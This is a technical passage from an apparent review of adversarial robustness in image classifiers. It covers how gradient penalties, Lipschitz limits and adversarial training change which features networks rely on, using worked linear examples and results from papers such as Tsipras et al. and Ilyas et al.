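On CIFAR-10, raising the temperature τ from 0.25 to 8 increased accuracy from 40.6% to 62.8%, but the share of images classified correctly with a guaranteed radius of 108/255 fell from 29.7% to 2.0%. These networks were small and trained without data augmentation; a better-tuned one reached 88.2% accuracy. In another test, two networks trained on small pictures of clothing started at temperatures of 1 and 4, and both finished at 2. Each was about 77% accurate, and they gave the same answer on 93% of the validation images, so they shared most of their mistakes. The final temperature apparently influenced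 their decisions more than the temperatures used earlier in training.

In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained networks of one design on CIFAR-10 with different limits on the Lipschitz constant and compared them with an ordinary network of similar design. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Lipschitz limit in training | No attack | Under attack, l2 length 0.5 | Guaranteed, l2 length 0.14 |
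|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1 | 47.5 | 55.9 |
| 4 | 78.2 | 51.8 | 62.1 |
| 16 | 85.5 | 46.1 | 47.2 |
| 32 | 86.7 | 41.9 | 30.8 |
| 128 | 88.6 | 32.8 | 0.8 |
| None | 93.0 | 0.3 | – |

If the limit only rescaled the scores, the first five rows would be identical. Chiron and colleagues' figures show that a limit imposed during training changes the network's decisions. They conclude that it changes the learned features, but reweighting the same features could produce the same pattern. The strictest limit is also worse than a limit of 4 in every column, so tightening a limit can reduce accuracy without improving robustness.

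### A linear example

A model with two inputs shows which decisions change and why. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input is a core feature equal to y. The second is a spurious feature equal to 3s, where s is +1 or −1 and agrees with y 95% of the time. The model's output is

f = w1·y + w2·3s,

and its input gradient is (w1, w2), the same as its weights. Training minimizes the average squared error plus a gradient penalty:

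average of (y − f)² + λ·(w1² + w2²).

The average of y·s is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so the average product of the two inputs is 2.7. Setting the derivatives to zero gives two equations:

(1 + λ)·w1 + 2.7·w2 = 1
2.7·w1 + (9 + λ)·w2 = 2.7

The solution is

w1 = (1.71 + λ)/D and w2 = 2.7λ/D, where D = 1.71 + 10λ + λ².

Without a penalty, the weights are (1, 0), so the model ignores the spurious feature. When the features conflict, the core feature pushes the output toward the correct label by w1, and the spurious feature pushes it toward the wrong label by 3·w2. The spurious feature outweighs the core feature when 8.1λ exceeds 1.71 + λ, that is, when λ is above about 0.24. The table shows outputs for y = +1, where a positive output is correct.

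| λ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Length of input gradient | Output, features agree | Output, features conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.85 | −0.42 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.46 | −0.34 |

Here the penalty creates a shortcut that standard training would have avoided. Accuracy on data like the training set falls only from 100% to 95%, but accuracy on the conflicting examples falls from 100% to 0%. At λ = 1 the two weights are almost equal, so a map of the input gradient would show both inputs as about equally important, although the spurious one contributes three times as much to the output.

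The solution changes because the spurious feature incurs a smaller penalty. To produce an output of 1 on its own, the core feature needs a weight of 1, which adds a penalty of λ. The spurious feature needs a weight of only 1/3, which adds a penalty of λ/9, but it also has an error of 2 on 5% of examples, which adds 0.2 to the average loss. The spurious feature gives the lower total once λ exceeds 0.225, which is close to the exact threshold.

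The penalty also increases robustness on most of the training distribution, as intended. Under the core-only rule, every example lies at a distance of 1 from the decision boundary. For very large λ, the weights approach the ratio 1 to 2.7. An example whose features agree then lies at a distance of 3.16, so an attacker has to move it about three times as far, but examples whose features conflict are misclassified. The same ratio maximizes the mean certifiable robustness among linear rules, so a very low temperature has the same effect as a very strong penalty.

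Swapping the amplitudes reverses the outcome. If the core feature is 3y and the spurious feature is s, their contributions are proportional to 1.71 + 9λ and 0.9λ, respectively. The core feature's contribution is more than ten times larger at every λ, so it decides every conflict. In general, if the spurious feature has A times the amplitude of the core feature and y·s averages r, a strong enough penalty lets the spurious feature decide conflicts whenever A²·r is greater than 1. With r = 0.9, an amplitude about 5% larger than the core feature's is enough.

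### The norm changes the shares

Now suppose both features predict the label perfectly, one with amplitude 1 and the other with amplitude 3. Any weights with w1 + 3·w2 = 1 fit the data, so the penalty alone determines which of them is the solution.

| Norm of the gradient minimized | Weights | Share of output, amplitude 1 | Share of output, amplitude 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | (0, 1/3) | 0% | 100% |
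| l2 | (0.1, 0.3) | 10% | 90% |
| l-infinity | (0.25, 0.25) | 25% | 75% |

Each unit of weight adds the same amount to the l1 norm, so the solution puts all the weight on the feature that yields the most output per unit. The l2 norm rises faster as a weight grows, so the solution also puts some weight on the weaker feature. The l-infinity norm depends only on the largest weight, so the other weight can rise to match it without increasing the penalty. Adversarial training with an l-infinity limit corresponds to the l1 penalty, the most one-sided of the three, because of the duality between gradient norms and attack norms.

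When a feature covers many pixels, its share depends on how far it moves the whole input, measured in the norm that limits the matching attack, rather than only on its amplitude in a single pixel. If the weaker feature is copied into nine pixels, each with amplitude 1, its share rises from 10% to 50% under the l2 penalty and from 25% to 75% under l-infinity, but stays at 0% under l1. Together, the nine copies move the input by 3 in the l2 norm, by 9 in the l1 norm (which matches the l-infinity penalty), and by only 1 in the l-infinity norm (which matches the l1 penalty). A large, faint pattern can therefore gain a large share under an l2 penalty, while an l1 penalty favours high contrast regardless of area.

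A sensitivity penalty favours features that involve large changes in the input, as measured by the penalty's own metric, whether or not the designers intended the network to use them. It can therefore remove a shortcut that depends on faint pixel patterns and strengthen one that depends on large changes.

### Standard training already leans the same way

When both features are perfect predictors, the l2 penalty only makes the function flatter. Gradient descent changes the weights by multiples of the training inputs, which here are (1, 3) and (−1, −3). Starting from zero, the weights keep the ratio 1 to 3 and stop at (0.1, 0.3), which is the l2 solution in the table. An explicit l2 penalty would shrink both weights in proportion, without changing any decision. An l1 or l-infinity penalty would still change the ratio.

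In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) use the related fact that the weights of a linear model with this penalty are always a weighted sum of the training inputs. The model therefore does not respond to changes in directions in which the data never vary, and removing slope in those directions does not reduce accuracy. The penalty conflicts with fit only along directions in which the data vary, where the amplitudes matter.

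With the imperfect spurious feature, gradient descent from zero eventually reaches the core-only solution, but it first settles near the weights (0.09, 0.28), where the spurious feature contributes 0.84 to the output and the core feature 0.09. It then moves toward the core-only solution about 56 times more slowly. If training stopped early, the spurious feature would still contribute most of the output, much as it does with a penalty.

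With more input dimensions, the correction may never happen. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift!*, trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs: a core feature of amplitude 1 that determined the label, a spurious feature of amplitude 10 that matched the label 90% of the time, and random noise in the rest. With logistic loss and no explicit penalty, the model classified every training example correctly, but its accuracy fell below 40% on data where the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

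On data that a linear model can separate, gradient descent with logistic loss approaches the direction of the weights with the smallest l2 norm that give every example a margin of at least 1. For a linear model, those weights also have the smallest input gradient, so training implicitly penalized sensitivity. In the example with only two inputs, this penalty would do no harm, because an example whose features conflict can reach a margin of 1 only if the core feature outweighs the spurious one, and the smallest weights that achieve this ignore the spurious feature. When there are also noise inputs, the model instead uses the spurious feature for most examples and fits the counterexamples by memorizing their noise, which is useless on new data.

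Puli and colleagues propose losses that push all margins toward the same value. They prove that, with fewer inputs than examples, equal margins force the linear model in their task to use only the core feature. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports shortcut learning in linear networks even with squared loss or controlled margins, so the pull toward large margins cannot be the only cause. A strong sensitivity penalty would also make the margins unequal. In the worked example, the squared loss is lowest when every example has a margin of exactly 1, but a λ above 0.24 overrides that target.

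### What carries over to deep networks

Part of the argument also holds for nonlinear networks. If a network has a Lipschitz constant of 1, its outputs for two inputs cannot differ by more than the distance between them. Among the inputs (y, 3s), the counterexample (1, −3), with label +1, is at distance 2 from the typical example (−1, −3), with label −1. Suppose the hinge loss requires a margin of 3. If the typical example gets its required output of −3, the counterexample's output is at most −1, which has the wrong sign. Raising both outputs would reduce the loss on the counterexample but increase it on the typical example, and typical examples are 19 times as common. So the 1-Lipschitz network with the lowest loss, whatever its architecture, misclassifies every counterexample. With a required margin below 2, the network with the lowest loss classifies every example correctly. Béthune and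 colleagues proved that a correct 1-Lipschitz classifier exists in both cases, but with a margin of 3, one that misclassifies the counterexamples has lower loss.

This argument assumes that the limit on sensitivity holds at every input. If the penalty applies only to the gradient at training examples, a deep network could in principle use only the core feature, staying flat at all four kinds of input and rising steeply between them. Training did not produce this kind of function in Varga's one-dimensional test, but we can't infer from the linear example what training does with photographs. The threshold of 0.24 is also specific to squared loss and these amplitudes.

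In a deep network, the input gradient also doesn't equal the weights. The Jacobian of a ReLU network at a given input is the product of all the layers' weight matrices with the inactive units removed, so Dherin and colleagues can say only that small weights are likely to make it small. The finding that an l2 penalty adds nothing in the noiseless case therefore may not hold. A deep network can also build new features, and the relevant distance is how much the pixel values must change to change a feature, regardless of how large the feature's value is inside the network. For a feature such as shape, that distance varies between photographs.

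Experiments find that ordinary nonlinear networks rely more on features with large amplitudes. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) generated data from a core feature that predicted the label 90% of the time and a spurious feature that was less predictive but had a larger amplitude. They compared each network's reliance on the spurious feature with that of the statistically best classifier. For linear models, the two were close. Adding a single hidden layer with ReLU or a similar nonlinearity made the network rely on the spurious feature more than the best classifier did, and greater depth increased the excess. The near-absence of bias in linear models is compatible with Puli's result, because the classes in Hermann's data overlapped and there were no noise inputs to memorize. A linear model therefore had one best solution, which it could reach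 whatever the amplitudes.

Hermann and colleagues then drew the two features as a circle and a square whose colours depended on the feature values, and trained a ResNet-18 on the pictures. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network relied too much on the circle, even though its colour was the less reliable guide. They suggest this may explain why networks often use backgrounds instead of smaller foreground objects. These networks had no explicit sensitivity penalty, so the experiments show a preference that a penalty could strengthen, but they don't test whether it does.

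## Do adversarially trained networks rely on different features?

The best evidence that a sensitivity penalty changes the features of deep networks comes from adversarial training. Adversarially trained networks usually classify ordinary images less accurately than networks with standard training. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that more training data does not remove this gap. With small training sets of handwritten digits, adversarial training improved accuracy, but with larger sets, standard training did better. Rescaled scores could not explain the lower accuracy, so Tsipras and colleagues looked to the features.

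### One strong feature and many weak ones

They explain this with a linear model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x1, equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features equals η·y plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51% of the time, but the average of the weak features does 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

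An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η = 0.06, a tiny amount compared with the noise, can push all the weak features toward the wrong class at once. Their average moves from 0.03 to −0.03, and the accuracy of a classifier that uses this average drops to 0.1%. The strong feature moves only from 1 to 0.94 and keeps its sign, so a classifier that uses it alone is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

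No classifier can have both high ordinary accuracy and high robust accuracy on this task. After the attack, a typical example of class +1 looks just like an example of class −1 whose strong feature is wrong. A highly accurate classifier must use the weak features to label such −1 examples correctly, so it also labels the attacked +1 examples −1. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with an ordinary error rate of e has a robust accuracy of at most 19e, so 99% ordinary accuracy limits robust accuracy to 19%.

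For a linear classifier, the worst attack lowers every margin by ε times the l1 norm of the weights. One unit of weight adds 0.03 to the average margin if placed on a weak feature and 0.9 if placed on the strong one, but in either case the attack subtracts 0.06. Adversarial training therefore drops the weak features, which Tsipras and colleagues prove for the hinge loss. They found similar behavior in linear classifiers for handwritten digits, where standard training put weight even on weakly correlated pixels, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation.

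*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that this attack does not produce proper adversarial examples. The numbers above support this, since the weak features in a typical attacked input favour the wrong class by odds of millions to one, and even an ideal classifier would change its answer. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off is not intrinsic to real image datasets, because their classes are separated. Tsipras and colleagues had allowed for this possibility, pointing out that even where an accurate and robust classifier exists, networks may get their accuracy from brittle features and lose some of it when training takes those features away.

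### Definitions of robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. Its usefulness is the average of y·f(x). Its robust usefulness is the same average after an attacker has changed each input to make y·f as low as possible:

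average of [ min y·f(x + δ), over all permitted δ ].

A robust feature keeps a positive average under attack. A useful, non-robust feature has a positive average on ordinary inputs and a negative one under attack. For a linear feature with input gradient g, the definition reduces to

robust usefulness = usefulness − ε·‖g‖,

with the norm dual to the one that limits the attack. Each weak feature in the linear model scores 0.03 − 0.06 = −0.03, and the strong one scores 0.9 − 0.06 = 0.84. Because the variance is fixed, multiplying a feature by a constant does not alter its robustness. What matters is how much slope it needs for its predictive power. The definition also takes no account of whether a feature is core or spurious, so a wide stretch of water behind a bird can be as robust as the bird.

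### Training on filtered images

Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt CIFAR-10 from the features of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For each training image, they picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels in 1,000 steps, until it produced nearly the same activations as the first image in the network's last layer before the output. They then gave the adjusted image the first image's label. Features the network does not use should stay as they were in the randomly chosen starting image, so they should have no connection to the new label.

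They then trained a new network on these images with standard training. As a control, they built another dataset the same way from a network with standard training. The table gives accuracy in percent on ordinary test images, with attacks limited in l2 length.

| Training | No attack | Length 0.25 | Length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
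| Standard, images rebuilt from the adversarially trained network | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Standard, images rebuilt from the standard network | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

The network in the third row had no sensitivity penalty, yet it withstood about half of the weaker attacks because of the images it was trained on. Adversarial training must have changed what the source network represents, because if it had only rescaled the original network's features, those images would have been like the control images. Much of the robustness did not carry over, which Ilyas and colleagues attribute partly to poor generalization and partly to differences between the rebuilt images and ordinary ones. The pattern was the same when the new network had a different architecture from the source, so the images did not simply encode the source's weights.

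### Training on relabelled images

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are useful by themselves by training a network on images whose labels look wrong. They chose a target class for each training image and perturbed the image, by an l2 distance of at most 0.5, until a network with standard training assigned it to that class. They then relabelled the image with the target class and trained a new network on the resulting dataset. In one version, they chose the targets at random. In the other, they always used the next class in the list, so every dog was labelled "frog". The table gives accuracy in percent on ordinary test images with their correct labels.

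| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine broad groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed, random target as label | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed, next class as label | 43.7 | 64.4 |

A network that learned from the visible objects in the last dataset would label dogs as frogs and get almost every test image wrong. The network trained on that dataset got 43.7% of CIFAR-10 test images right, so it must have learned features from the perturbations that also predict the labels of unmodified images. Adversarial training therefore discards some features that predict the correct label.

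### Leakage and plain bugs

*Distill* published several responses to these experiments in 2019. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh showed that the random-label result could also come from robust features. The visible object has no correlation with a random label, but the perturbation nudges robust features slightly toward the target class, and a new network can pick up and amplify that faint signal. Goh trained a linear model on this dataset using only ten provably robust features, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with the 63.3% above. (Goh gives the total as 88%, which is the figure for the ImageNet groups.) On the next-class dataset, the same method reached 6.81%, below the 10% expected from guessing, so the next-class result is the stronger evidence.

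In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that fool one network but not ten others trained on the same data. Under an l-infinity limit, these attacks succeeded 98.6% of the time on the target network and 0.8% on a newly trained one, compared with 99.6% and 52.1% for ordinary PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the next-class experiment with the new perturbations, the network trained on them matched the true labels on only 2.5% of test images and the shifted labels on 75.9%. These perturbations contained nothing useful to learn, so they exploited a flaw in one network.

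Even with ordinary PGD, the result depended on the attack's norm. Under l2 attacks, networks in Nakkiran's repeat matched the true labels on 33.2% of images and the shifted labels on 27.3%. Under l-infinity attacks, they matched the true labels on 23.7% and the shifted labels on 40.4%, so in that case the visible objects influenced them more than the perturbations did.

Nakkiran also built a task with no brittle features. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule withstands changes of 0.9 to every pixel. A ResNet-18 was robust after one pass through the data, but once it had been trained to fit 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 made it fail on almost every test image. To fit the wrong labels, it had to become very sensitive to small changes in the input. A sensitivity penalty could prevent this while the network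 still used the same feature, brightness.

In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and calls Nakkiran's kind "adversarial bugs".

The definition of a non-robust feature is also disputed. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh showed that adding a useless, brittle component to a robust feature can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. Nakkiran considers the definition vacuous because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all natural data. If adversarial training only replaced these counterparts with the robust features, it would make the network less sensitive to its input without changing any decision on natural images.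 Engstrom and colleagues reply that the next-class experiment rules this out as a full explanation. Perturbing such a counterpart, they argue, would flip only its useless component, so the new network could learn only to give the visible object the wrong label.

It is less clear what the non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many respond to small, meaningful parts of robust features, such as a dog's nose. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that they may be less useful than the relabelling results imply, because a network that learns only from useful features should also form good representations.

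### Reconstruction, shape, frequency and transfer

Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt their images starting from random noise. Images rebuilt from the adversarially trained network resembled the originals, while those from the standard network did not. New networks reached 84.1% accuracy when trained on the first set and 45.6% when trained on the second. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), the same group found the same contrast between reconstructions with larger photographs. A standard network can give nearly the same internal response to two images that look nothing alike, and adversarial training makes this much less common.

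Adversarially trained networks also seem to rely more on shape than standard networks do. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that adversarially trained networks did better than standard ones when image textures were altered, and worse when images were cut up and shuffled. The size of the shift is harder to state because shuffling and cue-conflict tests give conflicting results even for standard networks.

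Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer found that networks can also learn to classify images from high frequencies alone, meaning the fine detail that blurring removes. Engstrom and colleagues discuss this result as another case of useful information that people cannot see. Adversarial training shifts reliance toward coarse, low-frequency patterns. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin and colleagues (2019) found that adversarial training helped against noise and many kinds of blur. But it reduced accuracy from about 86% to 55% on images with severely altered contrast, a change that mostly disturbs low frequencies.

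In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), Salman and colleagues pretrained networks on ImageNet and reused them on twelve other image datasets. In one version, they retrained only the last layer. The adversarially trained networks often did better on the new tasks despite being less accurate on ImageNet. The last-layer results are further evidence that the features themselves differ, although a feature that is useful for a new task need not be one the designers intended for the old task.

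### Which useful features training leaves out

*Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation of why adversarial training can miss useful features. It analyzes data in which more than one feature can identify a class. Once a network has learned one of these features, learning another always lowers the ordinary training error but can raise the error under attack. When the error under attack rises, adversarial training does not push the network to learn the additional feature. In Tsipras's model, the weak features went unused because each was brittle, whereas here the outcome also depends on which features the network has already learned.

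The features a network relies on keep changing during adversarial training. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that networks use features shared between classes early on and abandon many of them later. Wheels, for example, help separate cars and trucks from animals, but they also raise the "truck" score on a picture of a car, which increases the loss. Dropping such features lowers the training loss but also lowers robust accuracy on new images. Two adversarially trained networks may therefore rely on different features just because one trained for longer. Memorization may also cause poor robustness on new images, and *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) cites 2025 theory that links the two.

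Designers can influence which features a network learns by restricting the attacks used in training. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) leaves the important regions of an image intact during training, so the network can keep some useful non-robust features there.

### Features that share directions

Another explanation locates the vulnerability in how a network stores its features. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. Suppose three features share two dimensions, at angles of 120 degrees. If their strengths are a1, a2 and a3, the network's reading of the first one is

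a1 − 0.5·a2 − 0.5·a3.

Natural inputs rarely contain many features at once, so the interference is usually small. But an attacker who lowers a2 and a3 by 0.1 each raises the reading of the first feature by 0.1 without changing the feature itself. In the small networks of *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small linear networks to identify which of several classes had the most evidence in the input. When the middle layer had as many units as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks could change the network's answer without also changing the correct answer. With fewer units, attacks succeeded, and the perturbations that PGD found matched those calculated from the overlaps between class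 directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match). In image transformers trained on CIFAR-10, these overlaps correlated with an attack's effect on the scores of uninvolved classes at 0.89 when the layer before the output had two units, but at only 0.16 when it had ten.

On this account, the same feature can be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on which other features share its direction. Adversarial training might work by rearranging features as well as by removing them. Stevinson and colleagues show that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, but not that it is necessary, and they leave the effect of adversarial training to future work.

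Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the effect of adversarial training on toy networks that had to pass 100 features through 20 units and reconstruct them. Adversarial training reduced the number of features represented per unit, and average interference in the standard network they examined was about twice that in its robust counterpart. The overlaps that remained formed very similar patterns.

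To study real networks, Gorton and Lewis used the ResNet-18s that Salman and colleagues had trained on ImageNet. They could not measure superposition directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few features at a time. The autoencoders reconstructed activity better in more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition. This inference is weaker than the toy result because activity that varies along fewer directions should also be easier to reconstruct. In Stevinson's transformers, strong weight penalties made activity vary along fewer directions but also made interference a better predictor of attacks.

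*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that adversarially trained models systematically drop non-robust features. It suggests that this happens because each feature that an attack flips adds to the loss, and because non-robust features interfere more with others. This explanation is a hypothesis, but it would reconcile the two accounts because dropping non-robust features would leave more room for the rest.

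### What carries over to gradient penalties

For linear models, much of the theory applies to gradient penalties, but the effect depends on the norm. An l1 penalty inside the loss removes the weak features of Tsipras's model, just as training against l-infinity attacks does. A strong l2 penalty makes the weights proportional to the average feature values for class +1, which are 0.9 for the strong feature and 0.03 for each weak one. The strong feature then contributes 0.9² = 0.81 to the average score, and the weak ones together contribute 10,000 × 0.03² = 9. The classifier still relies mostly on the weak features, which is more robust under an l2 limit because an attacker needs a perturbation of length 3 to cancel their average signal, but only length 1 to cancel the strong feature.

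Ilyas and colleagues prove a related result for adversarial training with an l2 limit. For two Gaussian classes with independent features, the standard rule weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance v. Adversarial training replaces v with

v/2 + c + √(c·v + v²/4),

where c grows with the attack limit. Suppose two features have means of 1 and 0.3 and variances of 1 and 0.01. Their standard weights are 1 and 30. With c = 0.1, the weights become 0.84 and 2.19, so training reduces the network's reliance on the low-variance feature without dropping it.

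An explicit penalty can be more dependable than adversarial training. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues study a linear model trained by alternating between finding the worst perturbation for the current weights and refitting the weights to the perturbed data. The attack makes each non-robust feature point to the wrong class, so refitting reverses the sign of its weight. The next attack then pushes the feature the other way, and the weights may never settle. On synthetic data, this procedure gave perfect ordinary accuracy and zero robust accuracy. Balcan and colleagues prove that if the formula for the worst perturbation is put directly into the loss, which amounts to an l1 gradient penalty, the solution gives non-robust features no weight. Practical adversarial training takes small steps between attacks,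 which may dampen the oscillation.

The filtering, reconstruction, transfer and superposition experiments on deep networks all used adversarial training. Robust accuracy still provides some evidence about gradient penalties, because a classifier that stays correct under attack must be using information that survives the attack. The gradient-penalized Swin Transformer of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues stayed correct on about half of the ImageNet test images under attack, so it must have used robust features on those images. This does not show whether it represents the same features as an adversarially trained network. One could test this directly by repeating the filtering experiment of Ilyas and colleagues with a gradient-penalized network as the source, and checking whether standard training on the rebuilt images again produces a robust classifier.

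## Why do the gradients of smooth networks look meaningful to people?

The input gradient of an image classifier has one entry for each pixel value, so it can be displayed as a picture. The picture looks like noise for a network with standard training, but often looks like a sketch of the object for an adversarially trained network. This resemblance has encouraged the view that sensitivity penalties lead networks to use the features that people use.

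### Pictures from a classifier

Tsipras and colleagues displayed the loss gradients of networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a simplified ImageNet, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping. The gradients of the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other details that people notice. Tsipras and colleagues then changed test images in the direction that raised the loss, by much more than the attacks used in training did. The changed images often looked like members of another class when the network was adversarially trained, but like noisy copies of the originals when it was a standard network. Andrew Ross and Finale Doshi-Velez had already reported both the interpretable gradients and the apparent changes of class for networks trained on digits and letters with an explicit gradient penalty.

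Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the effect to generate images. They sampled a blurry starting image from a Gaussian distribution fitted to one class, then repeatedly changed its pixels to make an adversarially trained ResNet-50 more confident in that class. They used the same network in similar ways to fill in missing parts of photographs and turn sketches into realistic pictures.

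On ImageNet, the generated images had an Inception Score of 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading purpose-built image generator at the time. They did much worse than BigGAN on Fréchet Inception Distance, another measure of realism (36.0 compared with 7.4, where lower is better). The Inception Score is higher for images that a separate classifier labels confidently, and Santurkar and colleagues point out that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too. The classifier used to generate the images was only 45% accurate on ImageNet, so recognizable pictures don't show that a network classifies accurately.

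The effect also occurs outside adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found it under randomized smoothing, which averages a network's output over many noisy copies of the input. They called such gradients perceptually aligned. The images they generated resembled the target class but often lacked overall coherence. For example, a picture of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes. More noise tended to produce one whole object, while less noise tended to scatter parts of the object around the image. The underlying network had also been trained on noisy images, which acts much like a gradient penalty. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) derives a gradient-alignment objective from the loss used in such training.

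Gradient maps can also look cleaner to people partly because of the penalty's norm. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the sparse maps of networks trained against l-infinity attacks to the matching l1 penalty, which pushes small gradient entries toward zero.

### On and off the data manifold

Natural photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. Srinivas and colleagues model them as lying on a surface, the data manifold, which has far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values. Any small change to a photograph then has an on-manifold part, which runs along the surface, and an off-manifold part, which is perpendicular to it.

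They define relative off-manifold robustness by adding random noise u to an image x and measuring how much of the effect comes from the noise's off-manifold part:

ρ1 = average of (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² / average of (f(x + u) − f(x))².

On-manifold gradient alignment is the corresponding ratio for the input gradient g:

ρ2 = ‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖².

Smaller values mean more off-manifold robustness and better alignment. If ρ2 is zero, the gradient lies entirely along the surface.

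If each image consists of two pixels with the same brightness t, a network with the score 3·x1 − x2 gives every image a score of 2t. Its gradient, (3, −1), is the sum of an on-manifold part (1, 1) and an off-manifold part (2, −2). Their squared lengths are 2 and 8, so ρ2 is 8/10 = 0.8. The score x1 + x2 also equals 2t on every image, but its gradient is (1, 1), so its ρ2 is zero.

Srinivas and colleagues prove that ρ1 and ρ2 become equal as the noise shrinks to zero. Small Gaussian noise u with standard deviation σ changes the output by g·u, and the average square of this change is σ²‖g‖². For off-manifold noise, the average is σ²‖g_off‖². The theorem therefore shows that the two descriptions are equivalent in this limit, but it doesn't explain why training should produce either.

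Their explanation starts with the loss. A gradient penalty is isotropic, meaning that it treats all directions alike, but the combined objective does not:

L(x, y) + λ·‖g_on‖² + λ·‖g_off‖².

The network needs some slope along the surface to give different images different labels, so the first two terms conflict. The off-manifold slope does not help the fit, so training can remove it without making the fit worse. In the two-pixel example, replacing 3·x1 − x2 with x1 + x2 cuts the penalty from 10λ to 2λ and leaves every output on the data unchanged. Cutting the penalty further would also shrink those outputs. For linear models, this follows because the weights are a weighted sum of the training inputs. For deep networks, Srinivas and colleagues argue that it also holds, but the argument still needs a rigorous proof.

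### Signal and distractor

Staying on the data manifold cannot fully explain why these gradients look meaningful, because changing the background of a natural photograph can also produce a natural photograph. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image into a signal and a distractor. The distractor is the largest set of pixels whose content is statistically independent of the label, and the signal is the rest. If cats and dogs appear in front of the same variety of backgrounds, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor.

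They then consider the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best possible classifier for someone who knows exactly how likely each image is within each class. If all classes are equally common, its gradient is

∇log p(y | x) = ∇log p(x | y) − Σ p(j | x)·∇log p(x | j),

where the sum runs over all classes j. Because the distractor does not depend on the class, every ∇log p(x | j) has the same values, d, at the distractor pixels. The probabilities p(j | x) sum to 1, so the gradient there is d − d = 0. The best classifier's gradient therefore covers only the signal. (This step tacitly assumes that, within a class, the background does not vary with the animal's appearance.)

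From this they hypothesize that gradients are perceptually aligned if and only if they lie on the signal manifold, the part of the surface traced out by changes in the signal. The division between signal and distractor depends on the dataset. When a dataset has many diverse classes, almost any background may carry some information about the label, which would leave no distractor. In Waterbirds, the background predicts the label, so it counts as signal even though the designers did not intend the network to use it.

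### Three regimes of robustness

To test the account, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with increasing amounts of a gradient penalty, a penalty on output changes under random noise, or randomized smoothing. They estimated the data manifold with an autoencoder, which compressed each image to 128 numbers and then reconstructed it, and they perturbed images along the estimated manifold and perpendicular to it. To measure perceptual alignment, they compared each network's gradients with the score ∇log p(x), as estimated by a diffusion model, a type of image generator. They made this comparison with LPIPS, a similarity measure known to match human judgements well.

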